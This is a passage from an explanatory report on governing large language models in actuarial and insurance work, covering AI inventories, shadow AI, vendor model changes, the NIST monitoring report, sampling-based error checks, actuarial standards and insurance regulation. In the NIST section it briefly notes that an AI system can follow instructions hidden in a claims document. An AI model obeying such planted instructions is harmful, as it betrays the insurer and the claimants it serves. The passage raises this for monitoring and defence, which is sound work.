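Listing uses is more practical. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, takes this approach in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In this non-binding draft of June 2026, the board asks institutions to assess the risk of each AI use case at the start and again later. The consultancy iason (2026) recommends that inventories cover the whole workflow around a generative model. A change to an LLM's instructions, the documents it receives or the software that processes the result can also change the answer.

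For the workers' compensation study, for instance, an entry could describe the use as "extracts body part and cause of injury from accident descriptions". It would name an owner and record the LLM's version, the saved prompt, the rules that sort the answers and the cost model that receives them. Casual requests could share one entry with a limit, such as "nothing that feeds a price or a reserve". People can cross that limit without noticing, because an actuary who asks for ideas about a growth factor and then adopts one has started a new use with the same tool.

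The law firm Skadden's commentary *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) suggests that firms with mature governance can often extend it to AI instead of building new structures. That seems right for the format of the inventory, which needs only a few new columns, but finding all the AI uses to list in it is harder.

### Use that escapes the list

Employees often use AI tools that their employer has not approved, a practice known as shadow AI. Estimates of how many do so vary widely. In a 2025 survey by the software company 1Password, 27% of 5,200 knowledge workers had used unapproved tools, according to Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports 59% in a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance,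 data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees surveyed in May 2026 had used tools they found for themselves.

The estimates vary partly because their definitions differ. In the May 2026 survey, 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. A worker at such a company who finds their own tool may not be breaking any rule. A stricter definition gives a lower figure. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees at large organisations in 12 countries and found that up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. The lowest estimate comes from 1Password, which sells security software and might be expected to exaggerate the problem.

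None of these surveys was about actuaries, who may be more careful than other office workers. But even at 27%, a department of 40 would have about 11 people using tools missing from its inventory. Senior staff may be no more careful, since 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved tools, though they were probably a small part of the sample.

Some unapproved AI use reaches data and systems that actuaries depend on. In a survey of 2,000 employees at British and US companies, reported by TechIntelPro, 33% had shared research or data sets through unapproved tools and 51% had connected such tools to other work systems. A spreadsheet that looks like a conventional model may therefore contain figures that an LLM extracted.

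Blocking AI tools on the company network does not stop employees from using them on their phones. It may also push them towards tools the company can't see, especially if approval is slow. According to the SOA Research Institute's January bulletin, one session at the Society of Actuaries seminar in Toronto described an "Approval Gauntlet" of legal, ethical and compliance checks. In the survey of 2,000 employees, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option.

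Even when a tool is on the approved list, an employer can't fully monitor its use if employees open it through a private account. BlackFog, a security company, cites a Verizon figure that 67% of people use non-corporate accounts on work devices to reach AI services. The employer's network records would show a visit to a permitted website, but it would have no copy of the request or the answer.

Unlisted use also makes the monitoring figures look better than they should. Suppose an insurer's listed tools produce 500 outputs a month with a 2% error rate, and its unlisted tools produce another 100 with a 10% error rate. If the insurer samples only the listed tools, it will report 2%, but the true rate is 3.3%, or 20 errors in 600 outputs.

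### When the vendor changes the model

Change control assumes the insurer decides when its model changes, as it can with Conning's scenario generator. When an LLM runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can change the model while the insurer's inventory entry stays the same.

An insurer can regain some control through version pinning, which means requesting a dated version of a model that stays the same for a time. Vendors often offer dated versions alongside a general name that always leads to their latest model. An insurer can request a dated version if it connects its own software to the LLM. Staff who use an ordinary chat application usually can't, and the vendor may also change the application's hidden instructions, search function or safety filters.

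Even when pinning is available, it doesn't remove random sampling or the small numerical differences from batching. It also ends when the vendor retires the version, which may happen long before people stop relying on the results. A regulator who asks about a reserve five years later can see the saved request and answer, but nobody can run the same LLM again. To keep that ability, an insurer would have to save a copy of an open model and run it on its own machines, which means maintaining it and going without the vendor's improvements.

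Retesting shows whether a new version is safe to adopt. The insurer runs the old and new versions on the same test set, several times each, and compares the answers case by case, because overall scores can stay the same when individual results change. Two versions that each get 4 of 200 cases wrong both score 98%, but if they fail on different cases, eight results have changed. One of the four new errors might affect a large claim. The insurer should also retest its prompts, because instructions that worked around a weakness in the old version may cause errors in the new one.

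Retesting takes time, and the vendor sets the deadline. If 40 uses depend on a model that the vendor will retire in three months, and each retest takes two days, one validator would need 80 working days but have only about 63. With an inventory that records the version behind each use, she could at least identify the 40 affected uses, and she could use risk ratings to decide which to retest first.

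The Financial Stability Board's draft includes business continuity among the risks institutions should manage when they rely on outside AI suppliers. For an insurer, that means having a tested backup model or a manual process for any AI-supported task that must be finished by a reporting date.

### What NIST found about monitoring

Organizations outside insurance also struggle to monitor AI systems in use. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-4. The report aims to map the difficulties of monitoring AI after release, with particular attention to generative systems.

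The report draws on 87 papers, expanded from an initial 23. It also draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted passages from the papers and comments from the participants into themes. The attendance figures add up to 216, although the report elsewhere gives a total of more than 250.

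The method is good for identifying kinds of problem, but it can't show how common they are, because nobody sampled organisations or inspected their monitoring. The workshops were also not closely connected to insurance. More than half of the participants at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and the list of federal agencies at the first included no financial regulator.

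Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column are illustrative and concern a tool that reads claims notes.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of injury causes it identifies correctly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed requests and slow responses |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often staff correct its answers |
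| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Hidden instructions in a claimant's document |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether health data goes only where the rules allow |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of claimants wait longer for payment |

Traditional actuarial monitoring mostly checks functionality. Unlike a reserve spreadsheet, an AI system can follow instructions hidden in a claims file and can lead its users to stop thinking for themselves. In the NIST report, human factors had the widest range of unsolved problems, including how users change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Asking users for feedback may not help much. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

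The report distinguishes gaps (areas that have received too little attention) from barriers (known obstacles). A central gap is the lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Another is that organisations often can't see a vendor's data or how its model works. One participant also raised the inventory problem of not knowing "who's using what systems where", including on personal devices.

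The barriers to monitoring include cost, a shortage of qualified staff and the speed at which vendors release new versions. Participants also found it hard to detect drift (a change in a system's performance over time) and lacked reliable correct answers to measure performance against. They could not agree on who should do the monitoring or how often.

Some of this may have improved since June 2025, when Rao and colleagues stopped collecting papers. The Society of Actuaries' *Artificial Intelligence Research Reports* page lists a practical guide to governing generative AI models from September 2026, and the Financial Stability Board released its guidance in October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). New guidance can fill a gap in standards but can't provide the missing correct answers.

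### Actual against expected

In the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Dale Hall discusses the NIST report and compares detecting drift to a core actuarial task, noticing when experience differs materially from what was expected. He thinks actuaries' skills carry over naturally to AI.

Life insurers, for example, compare actual deaths with expected deaths. If an actuary expected 100 deaths and 112 occurred, the ratio is 112%. Chance alone typically moves the number of deaths by about 10 either way, so she would probably keep her assumption and watch the next year's figures. If she expected 1,000 deaths and 1,120 occurred, the ratio would be the same, but chance typically explains a difference of only about 32, so she would look for a cause.

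This comparison works because a death is a clear event and the insurer learns of it fairly soon. It also works well for an LLM that extracts capital ratios from annual reports, because somebody can look up the correct ratio the same day and the only obstacle is the labour of checking.

For other uses, the right answer comes too late. If an LLM reads the claims department's notes and recommends a growth factor of 1.5, the insurer may not know for years whether that was a good choice. By then, the vendor will probably have replaced the model several times. The result will also be hard to interpret, because a court ruling that no actuary or LLM could have foreseen could push payments above the forecast.

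Sometimes an insurer never learns whether an AI system's output was right. If an LLM writes that reserves rose because claims are settling more slowly, no later event will prove that explanation right or wrong. The insurer also can't tell when an underwriting tool has rejected good applicants, because it never sees the claims they would have made. One paper cited in the NIST report describes correct answers in live systems as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

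Insurers can monitor an AI system by watching for changes in its output. Suppose an LLM has classified about 20% of injuries as back injuries for a year, and the share then rises to 30%. The insurer may have taken on a warehouse company whose staff lift heavy boxes, or the vendor may have altered the model. To find out, the insurer can run last year's injury descriptions through the LLM again. A share of 30% would mean the LLM has changed, while a share still near 20% would mean the claims have. This test doesn't show which classifications are correct, and watching for changes won't reveal an error the LLM has made consistently from the start.

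### Checking 50 outputs a month

To measure errors directly, people have to check a sample. The figures in this example are illustrative. An AI tool normally gets 2% of its outputs wrong. Each month, a checker picks 50 outputs at random and raises an alarm if 4 or more contain an error. If the error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding exactly k errors is:

P(k) = C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

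Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from 50. The table gives the results for the normal rate and for a rate three times as high.

| Errors found | Chance at a 2% error rate | Chance at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 37.2% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 23.1% |
| 4 or more (alarm) | 1.8% | 35.3% |

False alarms occur in about 2% of months, or once every four to five years. But when errors triple, the alarm sounds in only about 35% of months. It takes an average of 2.8 months to sound, and there is a 27% chance that it will not have sounded after three. If the tool produces 500 outputs a month, about 57 extra errors will have occurred by the time the alarm sounds.

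Those figures hold only if the checker finds every error in her sample. If she catches only 80% of them, the alarm sounds in about 22% of months. A month without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. The test is much better at detecting a large increase in errors. If an update raised the error rate to 20%, the alarm would sound in the first month 99% of the time.

Lowering the threshold to 3 errors raises the chance of detecting a tripling to 58%, but it also produces a false alarm about once a year. Staff who investigate several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. Larger samples improve detection without that drawback. In the next table, the threshold for each sample size keeps false alarms at about 2% or less, and each check is assumed to take 30 minutes.

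| Outputs checked a month | Errors that raise an alarm | False alarms at 2% | Alarms at 6% | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 1.8% | 35% | 25 |
| 100 | 6 | 1.5% | 56% | 50 |
| 200 | 9 | 2.0% | 85% | 100 |

Catching a tripling 85% of the time takes 100 hours a month for one tool, well over half of a full-time job. Hall notes that organisations often spend heavily on introducing a system without fully budgeting for the monitoring afterwards. Dave Dillon writes in the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute that AI's early stages bring more review and quality assurance work. That extra work can return when the vendor releases a new version.

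Adding up several months' results improves detection without requiring more checks. If the insurer keeps checking 50 outputs a month but raises an alarm when a quarter's 150 checks find 7 or more errors, it will detect a tripling of the error rate that lasts all quarter 80% of the time, with false alarms in about 3% of quarters. Using the monthly alarm three times would detect it 73% of the time, with a false alarm in about 5% of quarters. But the quarterly total comes after three months of bad output, so an insurer might also use a monthly alarm that goes off only when the error count is very high.

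### Where to concentrate the checks

Random sampling makes a meeting note as likely to be checked as a growth factor. If 450 of the 500 monthly outputs are notes and emails and the other 50 are used to calculate reserves, a random sample of 50 will contain only about five of the reserve outputs. If the error rate triples for the reserve outputs alone, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%, and the alarm sounds in about 3% of months, hardly more often than when nothing is wrong.

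If the checker spends the same 25 hours on all 50 of the outputs that feed reserves, the alarm sounds in 35% of months. More importantly, she can correct every error she finds before it reaches a reserve. But nobody then checks the notes and emails, so the insurer should still review a few occasionally, if only to see whether people have started using them for something more serious.

The Financial Stability Board's draft supports this approach. It recommends that institutions evaluate and monitor each use in proportion to its importance and risk. Money at stake is an obvious way to rank uses, but it also matters whether a later step would catch an error and how soon. An illustrative ranking for an actuarial department might look like this:

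| Use | Harm from an error | What else would catch it | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting growth factors from claims notes | Large | Perhaps nothing for years | Every output |
| Drafting commentary for a reserve report | Moderate to large | Possibly the actuary who signs | Every draft |
| Writing code for a reserve calculation | Large | Tests of the saved program | Full validation, then again after each change |
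| Summarising meetings | Usually small | People who attended | A few each quarter |

Although an error in the code could cost more, the code ranks below the commentary because validators can test a saved program thoroughly before anyone uses it. The ranking also depends on the inventory, since an insurer that lists only "assistant, 40 users" can't tell which outputs belong in which row.

An alarm based on error rates helps little with the rarest and most important uses. An insurer that produces four reserve reports a year would need 50 years to collect 200 of them, and the AI tool would have changed many times by then. The insurer has to check each report individually, and the reviewer can use monitoring figures from more frequent uses only as a rough guide to how suspicious to be.

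## What professional standards and insurance rules require

Professional standards and insurance rules already govern reserve reports, including those drafted by AI. Most of these standards and rules predate the common use of LLMs, so it is not obvious that they fit AI drafts.

Suppose an actuary has to write the memorandum that supports the reserve of 60. She gives an LLM the reserve sheet, last year's memorandum and this year's notes from the claims department. The draft includes these statements:

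- The reserve is 60.
- The growth factor of 1.5 comes from the payments for year 1.
- The claims department has made no material change to the way it pays claims.

The figures match the sheet. But the LLM copied the statement about the claims department from last year's memorandum, and that statement is no longer true. The department hired staff in year 2 and now pays claims faster, so the reserve should be 30. The actuary finds the draft clear and signs it.

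### Whether an LLM counts as a model

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board has sole authority to adopt Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs), which bind individual actuaries, whoever employs them. The standard most relevant to AI in actuarial work is *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, on modelling. It has applied to work done since October 2020, about two years before ChatGPT was released.

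ASOP 56 defines a model as "a simplified representation of relationships among real world variables, entities, or events", and the concepts behind it may be non-quantitative. A model has three parts, which take in information, process it and turn the output into useful business information. The output can be qualitative criteria for making decisions rather than a number.

The reserve sheet clearly fits. An LLM also takes in documents, processes them and produces something useful, but in training it learned how words follow one another. An actuary could therefore argue that an LLM writing about claims doesn't model them, just as a spellchecker doesn't. The counterargument is that a reader takes "no material change" as information about a real department, so the LLM has turned its inputs into a statement about the world.

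The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* (2024) states, "GenAI is a model; thus ASOP No. 56 applies." But the Academy's committee wrote the paper for voluntary use, and it is not binding. It also excludes "minor incidental use" of AI as a search engine, spreadsheet or writing aid.

The paper is ambiguous about whether an LLM that drafts a memorandum is a writing aid, because it also lists help with actuarial reports among the uses whose output actuaries should validate. A sensible reading is that it depends on whether the actuary or the LLM determines what the memorandum says. An LLM that shortens the actuary's sentence about the claims department is a writing aid. In this case, the LLM determined what the memorandum said about the department, and so supplied part of the argument for the reserve.

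Under its materiality test, ASOP 56 applies when, in the actuary's judgement, relying on a model's output has a material effect on its intended users. If a regulator accepted a reserve of 60 when it should be 30, the effect would easily be material.

The actuary is responsible for the memorandum whether or not the LLM counts as a model. If it does, she also has to understand it, test it and disclose how much she relied on it.

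### What the actuary has to understand

Long before LLMs existed, actuaries relied on models they could not fully inspect. The board began work on a modelling standard in the late 1990s because actuaries were pricing earthquake and hurricane insurance with models that other specialists had built. That work led to a narrow standard in 2000 and eventually to the broader ASOP 56.

Under ASOP 56, an actuary who has limited ability to understand someone else's model must disclose how much she relies on it. She should also make a reasonable attempt to learn what the developer built it for, how it generally works, what its results depend on most, and its main strengths and limitations.

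An actuary could probably learn this much about an LLM in an afternoon, but she couldn't tell from it that the claims department had hired staff.

An actuary with only a basic understanding of a model has better grounds to rely on it when specialists have tested it for the same purpose. ASOP 56 lets actuaries rely on experts, and suggests they consider how far experts in the field have reviewed or validated the model. An engineer can test a hurricane model against past hurricanes, but the developer of a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to have tested how well it explains a particular insurer's reserves.

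### What the actuary has to test

ASOP 56 requires "sufficient testing" and separate validation of the output. It lists tests an actuary might use but doesn't require any particular one. The table applies them to the example.

| Test | Reserve sheet | LLM's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Compare inputs with their source | Trace 100, 150 and 120 to the payment records | Check which documents the LLM received and how old they are |
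| Check formulas and logic | Recalculate the 60 | Check that the reasons support the conclusion |
| Change an input | Raise 120 to 121 and expect 60.5 | Add the new staff to the notes and see whether the draft changes |
| Compare with earlier runs | Explain why the reserve has moved | Look for statements that have stayed the same |
| Compare with actual events | See how well the method predicted earlier years | Ask the claims department what changed |
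| Compare with another model | Build a second sheet | Write down the main conclusions before reading the draft |

Most of the tests have a useful equivalent for text, though some need interpretation. A phone call to the claims department is the one most likely to expose the false statement.

Another provision, which fits the mistake almost exactly, says that an actuary who reuses a model should, where practical, evaluate whether inputs she has not changed since the last run are still appropriate. The factor of 1.5 is such an input, and if the LLM counts as a model, last year's memorandum is one too.

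The binding part of ASOP 56 does not require a model to give the same answer twice. Reproducibility appears only in an appendix on current practice, as an example of a control, qualified by "if the model allows for such reproducibility". The description of governance as "built for deterministic models" therefore fits insurers' procedures better than it fits this standard.

ASOP 56 gives much less guidance on how much testing is enough. The actuary decides, considering the model's purpose and complexity and the cost of further checks. Suppose a memorandum contains 80 factual statements and the LLM has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong. The illustrative figures below show how much the choice of check matters.

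| Check before signing | Share of errors caught | Chance that the signed memorandum contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55% |
| One careful read | 50% | 33% |
| Tracing every statement to a source | 95% | 4% |

An actuary who reads the draft once and one who traces every statement could both say they had tested it sufficiently, and neither would clearly be wrong under the wording of ASOP 56.

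The standard's requirements for review and records are also soft. An actuary "may consider" a review by another qualified professional and "should consider" preparing documentation. Any documentation she prepares should let another actuary in the same field assess whether the work is reasonable. She can also depart from the standard's guidance if she discloses any material departure.

The Academy's paper goes further on records, suggesting that actuaries save their prompts and the AI's responses. It also suggests they consider whether a validation method could miss the same errors as the AI, as may happen when one AI system checks another. This is good advice for the memorandum, but actuaries are not required to follow it.

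### Data, wording and responsibility

ASOP 23 covers data quality. According to the Academy's summary, actuaries should consider whether data are appropriate, sufficient and reasonable, look for questionable values, and disclose their reliance on data from others. If the LLM turned the payment of 120 into 102, the error would fall under this standard.

The notes about new staff probably would not count as data under ASOP 23, which defines data as numerical, census or classification information and excludes general or qualitative information. ASOP 56 does cover them, because its definition of data includes any facts that inform the choice of an input, and the hiring of staff clearly bears on the choice of 1.5.

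Checking data may also become harder. In Hulme's *Professionalism in the Age of AI*, an article for the Academy's magazine, Tim Geddes of the profession's counselling and discipline board warns that actuaries may receive data in nearly finished form. They will then need to question the technology as they would question the staff who prepared the data.

ASOP 41 governs communications, including the memorandum. The Academy's paper highlights the standard's requirements that communications be clear and disclose any reliance on other sources. The paper suggests that actuaries disclose whether they used AI to search, summarise, develop a model's inputs or outputs, or evaluate results.

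Clear wording can matter as much as correct figures. Michelle Iarkowski, another actuary in Hulme's article, points out that "material" has many synonyms in ordinary English but a specific meaning in actuarial disclosures. Suppose the LLM writes that there was no "major" change in claims payment. A general reader might not call the faster payment major, but it halves the reserve, so it is material.

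The standards are less clear about an assumption that an LLM chooses. Joyce Hwu, who serves on a task force revising a different standard, asks whether AI is now "another 'party'". Under a provision that ASOP 56 takes from ASOP 41, an actuary can disclaim responsibility for a material assumption or method that another party selected if she states that she relied on other sources. This makes sense when a client insists on a particular growth rate, but it is unclear whether she could disclaim the factor of 1.5 if an LLM recommended it.

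The Academy would almost certainly say no. In its paper, it holds actuaries responsible for all the services they provide, including the decision to rely on AI, and rejects the excuse "Well, that's what the model told me!" A disciplinary panel would probably agree. But the paper is not binding, so the panel would have to interpret a word that the board chose with people and organisations in mind.

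The Academy also warns actuaries against using AI to fill a gap in their own skills. If someone isn't qualified to write a reserve memorandum, using AI probably doesn't make them qualified. Uploading claims notes to a public chatbot may itself breach an actuary's duty of confidentiality.

All these duties fall on actuaries. If a data scientist or an accountant has the LLM draft the memorandum, the ASOPs bind only the actuary who signs it. She may not know which documents the LLM received and would have to find out before she could check the draft properly.

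### Revisions to the standards

The Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists no project on AI and no revision of ASOP 56 or ASOP 23. It does list an early-stage revision of ASOP 43, which covers estimates of unpaid property and casualty claims. That standard is relevant to the reserve of 60, so the board could use the revision to address AI in reserving.

The revision of ASOP 41 is further along. The Actuarial Standards Board received 28 comment letters on the second draft, according to its *ASB Approves Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41*. The main changes in the third draft concern disclosures and conflicts with other standards. Comments were due by 1 June 2026, and the board does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

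Kent (2026) submitted about 30 comments on that draft for the Academy's Casualty Practice Council. She doesn't mention AI, but she asks whether an actuary's remarks in an online meeting become an actuarial report if somebody records or transcribes them. A report carries more disclosure requirements than a conversation. With an AI notetaker in every meeting, an offhand remark about the reserve could raise that question every week.

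The board usually works slowly. In 2010, its Life Committee began the project that became ASOP 56, which the board adopted in December 2019 after four formal drafts and 139 comment letters. At that pace, a standard on generative AI begun in 2027 would be ready in about 2036. The board could move faster with a narrower project, but any detailed technical rule might be out of date by the time it took effect.

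### US insurance rules

Insurance rules bind the actuary's employer. The false statement about claims payments would be a problem under the existing rules on reserve opinions even if a person had written it. The newer rules on AI mostly address the risk that insurers will treat customers unfairly.

The NAIC, the state insurance regulators' joint body, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The bulletin is a template that takes effect in a state only when its insurance regulator issues it. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had issued it, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The count may be slightly off, since the same article gives an outdated start date for some European rules.

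The bulletin calls for insurers to have a written programme for AI systems that make or support decisions about regulated insurance practices. The programme should cover governance, risk controls, and models and data from outside suppliers. Its main purpose is to prevent decisions that harm consumers, in areas such as marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims. An insurer could include the reserve memorandum in its programme, but the bulletin gives it little reason to. This is a limitation because customers also suffer if an insurer sets aside too little to pay their claims.

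The NAIC is also developing questions that regulators can use to examine insurers' AI, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool). At its summer meeting, the NAIC (2026) reported that the pilot had started in 12 states in March 2026 and was due to run through September. In its timeline, the NAIC (2026) scheduled a revised version for possible adoption in November.

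Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes the tool's four parts, which cover how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs AI, how its high-risk systems work and what data they use. A regulator could learn about the drafting tool from the insurer's answer about how much AI it uses, but the detailed questions about high-risk systems might never apply to it.

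Regulators can choose whether to use the tool when they examine an insurer's conduct, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. But Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warns that in some states, an insurer that receives a request may have to take part. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the project before the pilot began.

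The NAIC also plans a registry of outside companies that supply data and models for underwriting and pricing. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the registry will not relieve insurers of their duty to check their suppliers. A vendor's presence on the list therefore doesn't count as validation of its model.

Colorado has gone further than the bulletin. A 2021 law prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or algorithms built on it, in ways that result in unfair discrimination. Such data can include credit histories, shopping habits and social media activity. The resulting Regulation 10-1-1, which Syed Raza describes in the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, applied only to life insurers at first. Since October 2025 it has also covered private car insurance and health benefit plans.

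Insurers under the regulation need written policies for choosing, testing and monitoring these models, an inventory of the models, and oversight by the board or senior management. Insurers brought under the regulation in 2025 had to file a progress report by 1 December of that year and must file annual reports from July 2026. A corporate officer signs each report, and insurers that don't comply must submit a plan to correct the problem.

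Raza sees a large role for actuaries in this work, because a signature on a compliance report is credible only if people who understand the models did the testing. But the regulation doesn't cover the reserve memorandum, because the LLM used payment records and internal notes, and nobody used the result to set a particular customer's price. It would apply if the same insurer fed shopping data into a model that sets car insurance prices.

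More states may adopt rules of this kind. On 4 December, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that Connecticut had proposed continuing tests of insurers' AI and mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions. Ongoing testing would address some of the monitoring problems NIST identified, but the proposal covers underwriting and claims, not reserves.

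### Canadian and European rules

Canada's *Guideline E-23* is much broader. According to the law firm DWW, it applies to federally regulated financial institutions but not to federally regulated pension plans. The banking and insurance regulator OSFI published the new version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

The new definition of a model covers the use of an LLM to draft the memorandum. The earlier guideline covered only methods that produce "quantitative estimates". DWW's *New Guidance for AI Models* explains that the new one covers models that process input data to generate "results", and it explicitly includes AI. An LLM that turns a reserve sheet and some notes into a memorandum produces results, though not a quantitative estimate.

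The guideline also clearly covers internal actuarial work. Insurance Business' *OSFI imposes strict AI oversight rules on Canadian insurance industry* lists actuarial pricing models alongside underwriting and claims systems. A Canadian insurer should therefore expect to list the drafting tool, rate its risk and decide how much validation it needs. The insurer can adapt this work to the risk because E-23 sets out principles and does not prohibit any type of model, as Mondaq's *OSFI Quarterly Release* notes.

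Validation might have prevented the false statement. Validators might have discovered in testing that the tool copies old statements from earlier memoranda. They could then have removed last year's memorandum from its inputs or told reviewers what to look for. But approval of the tool would not show that the new memorandum was correct, so the actuary would still have to check it.

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion advising national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classifies as high-risk. It covers data, record-keeping, explainability and human oversight, all in proportion to the risk. The opinion could apply to a tool for drafting reserve memoranda, though a supervisor would probably give it less attention than a tool that refuses claims.

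The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027. The duties would not apply to an LLM that only explains an insurer's total reserve.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it addresses | Covers the reserve memorandum? |
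|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Adopted by about 23 states and Washington, D.C. | Insurers in those states | Probably not |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | In force | Life, private car and health insurers | No |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Takes effect in May 2027 | Federally regulated financial institutions | Probably |
| EIOPA opinion | Issued in August 2025 | National supervisors | Possibly |
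| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 for insurance | Providers and users of high-risk systems | No |

An American insurer could therefore comply with its state's new AI rules without examining how an LLM drafts its reserve memoranda. The ASOPs and the older rules on reserve opinions matter more for that work.

### Whether actuaries need new standards

Many leaders of the US profession think the existing standards are adequate. Laura Hanson, who chairs the Actuarial Standards Board, told Hulme that the standards "continue to require the same level of professionalism". Darrell Knapp, a former chair, called ASOPs 12, 23, 41 and 56 "a pretty good set of standards when you use AI". ASOP 12 covers risk classification, so it matters more for pricing than for the memorandum.

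The case for principles-based standards is strongest when technology changes quickly. The Actuary's *The Life of an ASOP* explains that actuarial standards of practice set out principles, allow a range of appropriate practice and do not replace professional judgement. A duty to validate a model's output, for example, applies equally to a chatbot and to an agent that runs a whole mortality study. More specific advice goes out of date sooner, as with the Academy's paper, which covers applications as of mid-2024, before many actuaries had worked with agents.

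The example also supports the view that the actuary could know she did something wrong without a new rule. She signed a false statement without checking whether last year's information was still correct. An actuary who copied the old paragraph by hand would have made the same mistake. On this view, insurers need better habits, such as calling the claims department before anyone signs.

That argument is more useful for assigning blame after an error than for preventing one. A disciplinary panel can decide that the checks were insufficient once an error comes to light, but before signing, the actuary has little guidance on whether to read the draft carefully or check every statement, which takes much longer. Experiments on human review suggest that conscientious professionals can easily miss errors in a fluent draft, so telling her to use her judgement may not be enough.

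Other actuaries want the standards to change. Tricia Matson, the Academy's president and another former chair of the board, told Hulme that the profession must keep its standards up to date. She suggests adding people who know the new technologies to the teams that write the standards. David Sandberg, vice chair of an Academy committee on data science, also considers the existing standards helpful but expects some specific ones within a few years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Expert suggests AI ‘broadening’ actuarial mindset in insurance*.

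In May 2026, the Canadian Institute of Actuaries announced in its *Review of the Standards of Practice* that revisions on the use of AI were under consideration and asked for feedback. The institute had also published a paper in which two actuaries at the consultancy EY called for best practices specific to actuaries' use of generative AI, describing them as "crucial", according to Insurance Portal's *Senior actuaries call for best practices for generative artificial intelligence usage*.

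European actuaries have similar concerns. In *Addressing AI Risk in the Industry* (The European Actuary, 2026), an interviewee describes the work on principles as "okay" but "not enough". Asked how actuaries, data scientists and managers should divide responsibility for a model's results, the interviewee called it "the $1 million question". If an insurer can't answer it, each group may assume that another has contacted the claims department.

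A new standard could require actuaries to disclose when an LLM drafted a memorandum. A regulator could then ask how the actuary checked it. But the disclosure would not show which statements were false, and it would become less informative if nearly every memorandum included it.

A duty to keep the prompt, the documents, the model version and the original draft would be more useful. A second actuary could then see that the statement about the claims department came from last year's memorandum. Compliance would take little work, because insurers can save these files automatically. The duty would also make one of the Academy's suggestions mandatory.

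A rule requiring a source for every factual statement would probably have caught this error, because the actuary would have traced "no material change" to a year-old document. The rule would not catch omissions, however.

The Actuarial Standards Board was wise not to require in ASOP 56 that an LLM produce the same memorandum twice. An LLM could meet that requirement by repeating a false statement every time.

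The United Kingdom's approach is a compromise. Its Financial Reporting Council kept the principles in its main actuarial standard, TAS 100, and added examples about AI to the supporting guidance. The examples cover bias, understanding and communication, governance, and stability, according to FM magazine's *FRC issues AI guidance; IAASB increases commitment to technology*.

This approach would suit the question of how much checking is enough. An American version could describe an LLM-drafted reserve memorandum and show which statements the actuary traced, whom she called and what she saved. Guidance is easier to update than a standard. A careless actuary could still ignore the guidance, but would find it harder to convince a disciplinary panel that one quick read was enough.

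Guidance can't settle whether an LLM is a "party" whose assumptions an actuary may disclaim, because that depends on the binding text. The board could answer the question in one sentence, and the unfinished revision of ASOP 41 is an obvious place for it.
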